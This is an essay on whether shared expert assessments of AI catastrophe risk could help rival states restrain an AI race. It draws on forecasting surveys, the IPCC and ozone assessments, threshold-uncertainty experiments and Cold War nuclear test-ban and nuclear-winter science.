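The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 of them rated how much AI would matter by 2040, nine months after they first answered the same question. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the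 gap roughly halved. Most individuals moved little, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier answer.

This is better evidence of convergence than either earlier project produced, and it came during a period of rapid AI progress. But it is about the size of AI's effects, and people who agree that AI will be as important as electricity can still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

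*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about harm, given in May and June 2026. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for smaller disasters, meaning events that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The median expert saw a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster saw 70%. The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, depending on how fast AI advanced up to 2030.

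| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The 2026 respondents were different people answering about specific scenarios, so the two surveys don't establish a trend. But they give no sign that four years of faster-than-expected progress made the typical expert more afraid.

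The 2026 figures come closer than the Safety Report or the UN panel to what a government needs when deciding on restraint, because they give separate risks for fast and slow progress. Suppose a government treats fast progress as the result of racing and slow progress as the result of mutual restraint. By 2100, racing then carries a 10% risk and restraint a 2% risk. In the worked example, mutual restraint is worth 0.49 to each state and racing alone is worth 0.40, so restraint is stable, although each state would need to be 84% confident that the other will hold back. If the government looks only as far as 2050, the risks are 5% and 1%, and racing alone is worth 0.70 while mutual restraint is worth 0.54, so it would race. Two governments could therefore accept the same risk estimates but face different incentives because one plans further ahead.

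That comparison is rough, since AI could advance quickly or slowly whether or not states are racing. Still, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one.

### What a panel could report

An international panel would have to summarise a much wider range of opinion than 22 people can represent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, drew 2,778 responses in late 2023 from people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Many respondents were individually uncertain. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to something as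 bad as human extinction.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of the 1,321 researchers who estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

A panel could publish this spread, a middle value, or only what every member accepts. That choice could determine whether a government near the threshold in the worked example races.

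| What the panel reports | Figure | What a government that adopts it does |
|---|---|---|
| The median | 5% | Races whatever its rival does |
| The mean | 16.2% | Restrains itself if at least 42% confident in its rival |
| The middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | Can justify either choice |
| What everyone accepts | No figure | Keeps its earlier estimate |

One reason to use the median is that a few extreme answers can't distort it. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was also considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, though only on questions about the near future. But a government that gave every expert equal weight should use the mean, because the expected value of its policies depends on the average probability. The people who answered 70% raise that average a great deal. A panel that printed only the median would make the danger look smaller than its members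 believe on average.

Both figures depend on who answers and what the question covers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question before the event was between 40% and 60%, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe in that study could mean losses of $100 billion with no deaths. Comparing this figure with the 6.7% threshold would mislead a government, because the threshold is based on a far worse outcome.

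Officials may also ask an AI system what experts think. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that such systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

A panel that reports only what all its experts accept avoids false precision but leaves governments' beliefs unchanged. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 6%, for example, would keep racing. The AI reports come close to this approach when they describe loss of control as a possibility on which experts disagree. A panel could make the approach more useful by reporting agreement on narrower points. For example, experts might agree that faster progress raises the risk, or agree on which test results would lead both sceptics and worried experts to raise their estimates.

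Publishing the spread of estimates is the most honest option, but each government can then pick the experts it prefers, and its rival can't tell which ones it picked. The spread helps most if governments treat it as a measure of their own uncertainty. In the adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, and a government can weight these figures without deciding which group is right. If it gives the concerned group a weight of one third and the sceptics the rest, its own estimate is about 6.7%, just enough for restraint to become possible. At equal weights, the estimate is 10% and the trust required for restraint falls to 69%. If the concerned group gets a weight of only a quarter, the estimate is about 5% and the government chooses to race.

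## Have climate and ozone assessments changed what governments believe?

Scientists from rival states have reported jointly to governments on the ozone layer since the 1980s and on the climate since 1990. Governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals less than two years after the first full international ozone assessment. They have also approved increasingly firm statements of the danger from climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half over the same period. The assessments probably changed beliefs in both cases, but governments acted on them far more readily where action was cheap.

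### How governments come to approve a climate report

The IPCC, founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Its unpaid authors assess published work. The rules that the IPCC (2013) follows divide the job into six steps:

1. Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau that the governments elect chooses among them, aiming for a range of views and regions.
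3. Other experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
4. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
5. Governments comment in writing on the summary for policymakers.
6. Delegates meet and approve the summary line by line, consulting the lead authors to keep it consistent with the chapters.

Governments also "accept" the full report, which means they consider it balanced but have not negotiated every sentence. The cover must state that they have not approved the report in detail. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what each government asked for in the written reviews.

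Authors describe uncertainty with two standard scales. One gives their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how strong and consistent the evidence is. The other assigns probabilities to words that express likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
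| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These terms would not help much with AI catastrophe, because "very unlikely" covers both sides of the 6.7% threshold in the worked example. Two governments could both read the term correctly, yet one could take it to mean 3% and race while the other took it to mean 8% and preferred mutual restraint. Under the panel's guidance, authors also give probabilities only when the evidence is good enough, and otherwise describe the evidence and state their confidence. On loss of control, they would probably make a low-confidence statement without a number, much like those in the existing AI reports.

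The scales make changes over time easy to see. In 1995, governments agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2001, they approved "likely" for the claim that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. Their rating for the human role in that warming rose to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 they called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Oil exporters, which had reason to prefer weaker wording, approved each of these summaries.

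### What approval buys

A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda, since its own delegates had the chance to object. Approval also comes closer to creating common knowledge than the AI assessments do, because delegates watch each other agree to the text, while the experts who write the AI reports give governments no such role. But the delegates see only agreement on wording, and a government can agree to wording it doesn't intend to act on.

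Governments can approve the text of a scientific assessment without committing themselves to its findings, as happened with the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C. Governments requested the report at the 2015 Paris climate conference and approved its summary in October 2018. The summary said that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. The American delegation added that its acceptance did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

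At Katowice, the four governments objected to "welcoming" the findings because that might have implied a duty to act on them, but they did not reopen the debate over the science. Approval had therefore partly worked, because it narrowed the argument from whether the findings were true to what governments should do about them. With AI, whether states race depends on what they think the findings require them to do.

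An American decision in 2001 supports the same conclusion. President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set emission limits for developed countries. His administration then asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether the IPCC's account of the science was sound, although American delegates had already approved the IPCC's text. The academy largely confirmed the account, and Bush cited its findings in a speech that June. He still rejected the treaty, partly on the grounds that it would hurt the American economy and exempted China and India.

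### What approval costs

Approval by consensus lets governments remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, delegates approving a summary cut figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, because some feared the grouping would be used against their countries in treaty talks. The data stayed in the chapters of the full report, which far fewer officials read.

Caution can also come from the authors. In 2007, the panel projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors found too little published work to estimate it. They disclosed the omission, but a reader who looked only at the range would have missed the worst outcomes. An AI panel would face the same difficulty with loss of control, where the worst outcomes are also the hardest to estimate.

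The largest drawback at the moment is delay. Governments have not agreed when to publish the panel's seventh set of reports, and its October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. Most governments want all three main volumes out in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest opponents. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), opponents argue that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so meeting the deadline would squeeze the work into less than three years and politicise the science.

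The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed a budget for 2027 at a resumed session in early December but put off the timetable until March. If Skea was right, the objectors have probably blocked publication by the end of 2028 without persuading the other governments, because the panel decides by consensus and they only had to keep disagreeing.

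With AI, there would be even less time for delay. At the growth rate Bengio and colleagues reported, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would grow more than 300-fold over a five-year assessment cycle.

### The American withdrawal

Government approval of IPCC reports matters most when the most important states take part, and the United States has stopped doing so. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, it missed a plenary session in early 2025 for the first time since the panel was founded, and it missed another that October. It nominated no authors for the current reports and paid nothing in 2025, after providing about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. NASA also ended its contract to support the working group on cutting emissions.

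On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international bodies, on the grounds that membership was "contrary to the interests of the United States" (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so in practice the United States leaves by not taking part and could return by sending delegates again.

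Fifty-five scientists at American institutions are still among the authors, and universities and charities have raised money for their travel. The next reports will therefore reflect American expertise, but if the US government stays away, other governments will not learn from them what it accepts. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published its own review, by five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change. Even after approving a shared assessment for decades, a government that no longer likes it can commission another.

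### The ozone assessments

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would break down in the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans; Britain and France do not |
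| 1979–84 | The US National Academy of Sciences lowers its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to 2–4% |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which requires research but no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| Early 1986 | About 150 scientists from 11 countries publish a joint assessment |
| September 1986 | DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supports international limits |
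| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by 1999 |
| March 1988 | A panel of more than 100 scientists blames CFCs for the Antarctic loss; DuPont decides to stop making them |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC use by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay |

NASA coordinated the 1986 ozone assessment, and the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and several other agencies sponsored it. Governments did not approve it line by line. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that its authority came from its broad range of authors. Earlier reviews had come from separate national bodies, so each side in the talks could cite the one that suited it. After 1986, negotiators had a single text that was hard to contradict.

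The political scientist Peter Haas credits experts with much of the outcome. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he describes an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem, standards for judging evidence and policy goals. This one linked atmospheric scientists with officials at the UN Environment Programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department. Haas argues that its members persuaded their governments that CFCs were dangerous, and that states moved towards strict controls where the network had gained influence over policy.

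The rival account, set out in Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta's *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), explains each state's position by what it stood to gain or lose. States that are vulnerable to the damage and can cut pollution cheaply push for a treaty, while those that are less vulnerable and face high costs resist. The United States fits this well. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring roughly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefit to the United States of doing so would have been about $1.4 trillion.

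If those figures are roughly right, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other states did. The American government therefore did not need to trust them, and was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Ozone is a less encouraging precedent than it first appears, because in the AI example a state that holds back while its rival races always does worse than it would by racing.

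The sequence of events gives each account some support. In 1986 and 1987, the United States wanted CFCs almost eliminated, while the European Community, with Britain and France among the most reluctant, preferred a limit on production. All of these governments had the same scientific assessment, and British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone loss. Their disagreement is therefore easier to explain by commercial interests than by differences in scientific knowledge. European producers had large exports to protect, and American producers had already lost much of their spray-can market.

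Estimates of the danger had also been falling before the talks became serious, which doesn't fit well with the idea that alarming science drives governments to act. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole reversed that trend, but scientists still disputed the hole's cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the negotiators largely set the discovery aside.

The events of 1988 support Haas's view. The scientists' panel reported on 15 March, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, though the cost of replacing them can't have changed much by then. Over the following year, Britain went from resisting controls on CFCs to leading the effort for them. But DuPont already faced limits under the protocol and hoped to profit from substitutes, so belief alone doesn't explain its decision.

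The two accounts overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. The $3.6 trillion estimate depends on how much ozone CFCs destroy and how many cancers result, so nobody could have known what was in America's interest without the science. The assessments seem to have affected how far governments went more than which of them led.

### Why some governments trusted the reports more than others

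Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson compared many such cases in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They found that an assessment influences people to the extent that they see it as salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it bears on decisions they face, credible if they think its claims are true, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took account of their interests and views. Each audience judges this for itself, so the same report can persuade one government but not another.

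Early climate reports had much less influence in developing countries than in rich ones. Few of the scientists who wrote the IPCC's first report, in 1990, came from developing countries, and many officials there saw climate change as a problem that rich countries had caused and now wanted others to help fix. *Big Science, Small Impacts—in the South?* (Frank Biermann, 2001) examines the Indian case, including a dispute over methane from rice fields. An American estimate put India's emissions at about 38 million tonnes a year, but Indian scientists measured about 4 million. To Indian critics, the error looked like an attempt to shift blame from Western cars to Asian farmers.

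The reports lacked legitimacy in India because few Indians had helped write them, and they lacked salience because they contained little about what Indian officials had to decide. The rice dispute then also damaged their credibility. The panel responded by bringing in more authors from developing countries and paying for their travel. Its rules now call for at least one author from a developing country in each group, and normally two or more. As more Indian experts took part, Indian experts took more notice of the reports. India's current objections to the timetable show that taking part doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but they concern the schedule and use of the reports more than whether the climate science is correct.

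The three qualities can also conflict. Line-by-line approval makes a report more legitimate to governments, but anyone who suspects diplomats softened it may find it less credible. The American withdrawal from the IPCC also shows that a government can lose interest in an assessment after an election at home, even when the authors and procedures have barely changed.

### What happens when people agree about the danger

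Laboratory games can separate the effect of shared beliefs from other influences, which real cases can't, though the stakes are much smaller. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would end up owing money. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

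When the group knew that the threshold was 150 chips, each student's fair share was 15, which cost €6. If the other nine gave their share, a student ended up with €12.50 by doing the same and €2.75 by giving nothing, which caused the catastrophe. This made it an assurance game, in which nobody gained by cheating on a cooperating group, but giving nothing was still the best reply to a group that gave nothing.

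In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be any number of chips between 100 and 200. Each additional €1 chip in that range lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. It was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the student who bought it, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the pool. The group would have done best by giving 200 chips, but each student had a reason to leave the buying to others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

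| Threshold | Loss per student | Average chips given | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold greatly reduced it. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than groups that did, about 166 chips against 150, but gave half as much. In the groups that knew the threshold, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged, while in those where only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

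The experimenters told all these students the same probabilities, and the students had no reason to doubt them. The students agreed about the danger but still failed to avoid it. Governments are unlikely to get a shared assessment as good as the one these students had.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, with 500 students, that tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. In theory, full cooperation can hold only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, or 15 / 0.95, about 15.8 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten avoided catastrophe for certain, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, just over the limit, none avoided it.

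### Which condition AI resembles

For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which people could no longer keep control. Nobody knows where that level is, or whether there is a single one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters, and that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to them. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds, so even the least successful groups faced less uncertainty than there is about AI.

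The problem recurs with each new generation of AI. Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to arrive with any of the next 20. The next generation then carries a 5% risk, but building all 20 would make disaster certain. A government that decides on each generation separately can tell itself that the next one is probably safe and that its rival will build it anyway.

The same formula can be read more hopefully, because the dividing line moves with the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would have been about 105 chips, and full cooperation could have held even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. An AI catastrophe would be a far greater loss, so two governments that feared it might cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. They would still need to trust each other, because giving nothing would remain an equilibrium.

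*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether better science might arrive in time to help. Groups of six played a ten-round game. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range. The comparison below counts the groups that gave at least $120, the middle of every range.

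| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| $84–156 after the warning | 40% |
| $108–132 after the warning | 70% |

Only the precise warning made much difference, and the rise from 30% to 70% could still have been chance because each condition had only ten groups. The groups with the precise warning needed to give $132 to be sure of avoiding catastrophe, and only a fifth of them did.

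*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports more mixed results from a larger experiment with 750 people. Uncertainty significantly reduced giving when the average threshold required three quarters of everyone's money, but not when it required about half. So cooperation may survive uncertainty if the sacrifice is modest. When a warning showed that the threshold was higher than players had thought, they gave more, but often too little to reach it. This suggests that governments might agree on AI precautions that require little sacrifice long before they could agree to give up the lead in AI.

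An "if-then" agreement would replace the unknown threshold with a known one, such as a test result at which both states must stop. This would make cheaters easier to identify, but crossing the agreed line would not automatically cause a disaster. Barrett observes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that near a known natural threshold, the threat of catastrophe deters states from breaking the agreement. States would have to enforce a negotiated threshold themselves.

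The ozone treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining. Barrett and Dannenberg see such penalties as the remedy when fear of an uncertain threshold isn't enough to make countries cooperate. The ozone assessments could persuade governments that CFCs were worth giving up, but the treaty's trade rules discouraged them from leaving that to others. If an AI assessment convinced Washington and Beijing only that a dangerous level of capability lies somewhere ahead, neither would face such a penalty for continuing, and each would have to judge for itself whether the other was about to stop.

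## What happened when Cold War scientists assessed a danger together?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists reached joint conclusions about nuclear tests, nuclear war and missile defence while their governments aimed weapons at each other. These cases are closer to the AI race than the climate and ozone assessments are, since those mostly involved commercial rivals. The scientists could often agree, but governments acted on their conclusions mainly when leaders had other reasons to want a deal.

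### The Geneva conference of 1958

By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout had turned much of the public against nuclear testing. The American and Soviet governments both talked about a ban, but neither could rely on it if the other could test in secret. The United States wanted to settle how to monitor a ban before negotiating one, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the monitoring. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts couldn't solve a political problem, but in May 1958 he agreed to let them try.

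Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called their task a "purely scientific technical matter" and saw no need for political guidance. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

The experts soon agreed that they could detect most explosions in the air or at sea from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, which look much like those of a small earthquake. The experts had data from just one such explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how the two sides bargained over the number of monitoring stations.

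| Proposal | Stations | Western estimate of what it could identify underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | 5% of events at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5, 90% at 20 |
| First Western | About 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| Agreed, from a British plan | 160–170 on land, about 10 on ships | 90% at 5 kilotons, few at 1 |

The agreed system still could not distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from explosions of about 5 kilotons, so inspectors might have to visit the sites.

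The meeting changed what some Americans believed about Soviet intentions. Many US delegates arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a test ban it could cheat on. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville's account for the CIA, reports that every Western delegate he asked had since abandoned that view. The Soviets had pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch 1-kiloton tests, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. They had also accepted 15 to 20 stations on their own soil, foreign observers on air-sampling flights, and the principle of inspection. In assurance-game terms, the conference raised trust in the Soviets without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

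But the two governments drew different conclusions from the report. By October, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow was arguing that prior agreement on inspection was no longer necessary because the experts had found monitoring feasible.

In agreeing to the report, the American scientists also decided how much secret testing the United States could tolerate, since no system could catch every test. Nobody had authorised them to make that decision. James Fisk, the head of the American delegation, tried to find out whether Washington considered the British plan an acceptable risk, but he couldn't get an answer. The scientists agreed to the plan anyway, and it became the basis for the diplomats' talks.

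### New data, old suspicions

The diplomats began work on 31 October 1958. Underground tests in Nevada that month had produced new seismic records, and on 5 January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that the experts had been too optimistic. One of the main ways of telling explosions from earthquakes was less reliable than the experts had thought, and there were about twice as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as they had estimated. The agreed system would work well only for explosions above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. Catching smaller tests would require more stations and inspections.

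Tsarapkin accused the Americans of using the data to justify sending ten times as many inspection teams. That spring he said scientists who wanted to prove detection difficult "would prepare their experiments correspondingly", and he named Edward Teller, a prominent American opponent of a ban.

His suspicion had some basis. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a separate test ban, and the new data helped their case. At Teller's suggestion, scientists at RAND had also calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. But Hans Bethe, a physicist who had told the 1958 conference that such concealment was impossible, accepted the theory. He strongly favoured a ban, so his change of mind was good evidence that the theory wasn't just a political manoeuvre.

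The way the Americans presented the data made matters worse. Eisenhower wanted to tell the Soviets the truth, and opponents of a ban would probably have leaked the findings anyway. But the Americans offered no plan for repairing the monitoring system, partly because officials doubted their agencies could agree on a reasonable one, so the Soviets had to guess what the Americans would demand.

Experts from both sides met again in November 1959 to examine the new records. Kai-Henrik Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they fitted different lines to the same few explosions. If *M* is an explosion's seismic magnitude and *Y* its yield in kilotons, the two formulas were:

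- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. This small difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. The estimate from the 1958 conference was 10,000.

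The Soviets had left out some smaller explosions and readings from distances where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. The Americans used all the readings and accused the Soviets of distorting the data. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text and objected that the American instruments did not meet its specifications. Fisk replied that no existing instrument did.

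Barth found that the scientists divided entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. But he found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to disagree. The data were so sparse that honest experts could interpret them in ways that suited their governments. Their earlier agreement had also become a negotiating position, so any correction looked like an attempt to change the terms.

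Monitoring nuclear tests turned out to be much easier than the Americans had feared. Richards and Zavales (1996) recall in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that a leading government seismologist told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero.

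The error affected the dispute over inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted to inspect 20 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union, while Moscow offered three. The Americans thought there would be 60 to 100 such events a year above the proposed treaty's threshold. Twenty inspections would therefore cover 20% to 33% of them, and three would cover at most 5%. Later American research lowered the estimate to 10 to 15 events. Three inspections would then have covered 20% to 30%, about the share Washington had wanted from 20 inspections.

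The United States lowered its demand in 1962, but the two sides never agreed on a number. After the Cuban missile crisis, they settled for a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Better data in 1959 might not have prevented these tests, since Jacobson and Stein doubt that the US Senate would have approved even the full ban that the United States proposed in 1962.

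### Preparing for a treaty nobody was negotiating

In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. This avoided the question of whether to ban nuclear tests. The group kept meeting when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union deteriorated, and it held its thirty-second session in the summer of 1991, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

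The group designed ways to share seismic data and tested them in international exercises. *GSETT 3*, a paper on the plans for the third and most ambitious exercise, explains that it was intended as a realistic trial of collecting and processing data from a global network. Countries could therefore test the methods on real signals before they had to rely on them to enforce a treaty.

Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, after the UN General Assembly unanimously supported them. Under their mandate, negotiators had to take the group's work into account, and in March the group sent them a report on seismic monitoring, the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). In *Monitoring a CTBT*, Frode Ringdal (1996) drew lessons from the third exercise while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty's monitoring system. Ringdal had been the group's scientific secretary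 throughout its 20 years, so he had experience that the negotiators of 1958 lacked.

Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The group had made the treaty easier to monitor, but it had been working for nearly 18 years before negotiations started. The end of the Cold War explains the timing better than any advance in seismology. Technical agreement also didn't guarantee ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents still doubted that monitors could detect small tests.

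### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues reported in *Science* that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block most sunlight and cool the land below freezing, even in summer. If they were right, a large enough first strike could ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back. The argument that an AI race is dangerous to its winner uses the same reasoning.

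Soviet scientists soon found severe cooling with a climate model they had adapted from an American one. They also relied heavily on American estimates of the smoke, so their result was not a fully independent confirmation. In 1985, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international scientific body, published a broader review. About 300 scientists from some 30 countries, including both superpowers, concluded that famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions.

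Later models showed less severe cooling, which some researchers called "nuclear autumn". By then many people, including political leaders, had heard the original warning.

Some critics dismissed the hypothesis as Soviet propaganda. Ridley, a science writer, quotes Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected, as saying he was told that Soviet scientists considered the theory "completely ridiculous" but that it was useful for frightening the West. Tretyakov's account is second-hand, and he could not judge the science. The propaganda claim is also hard to reconcile with the American origin of the 1983 paper and the findings of American government laboratories. Documents published by William Burr (2024) show that scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, expected in a 1983 study that a nuclear exchange would "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature".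 An interagency study in 1988 projected severe disruption to food production.

It is more plausible that Moscow took a finding it had not invented and used it for propaganda, which would not make the finding false. The hypothesis suited Soviet policy because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army. *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (Gertler, 1985) warned that the hypothesis gave America's allies another reason to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. In December 1984 the CIA, in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, examined what Soviet leaders believed about the hypothesis and how far they were exploiting it for propaganda. The CIA expressly did not judge whether the hypothesis was correct.

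The evidence that warnings of nuclear winter changed leaders' minds is limited. President Reagan had been saying since 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. In a February 1985 clip shown by Retro Report, he cited the warnings of "a great many reputable scientists" that nobody would win such a war. The Pentagon told Congress in March 1985 that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence.

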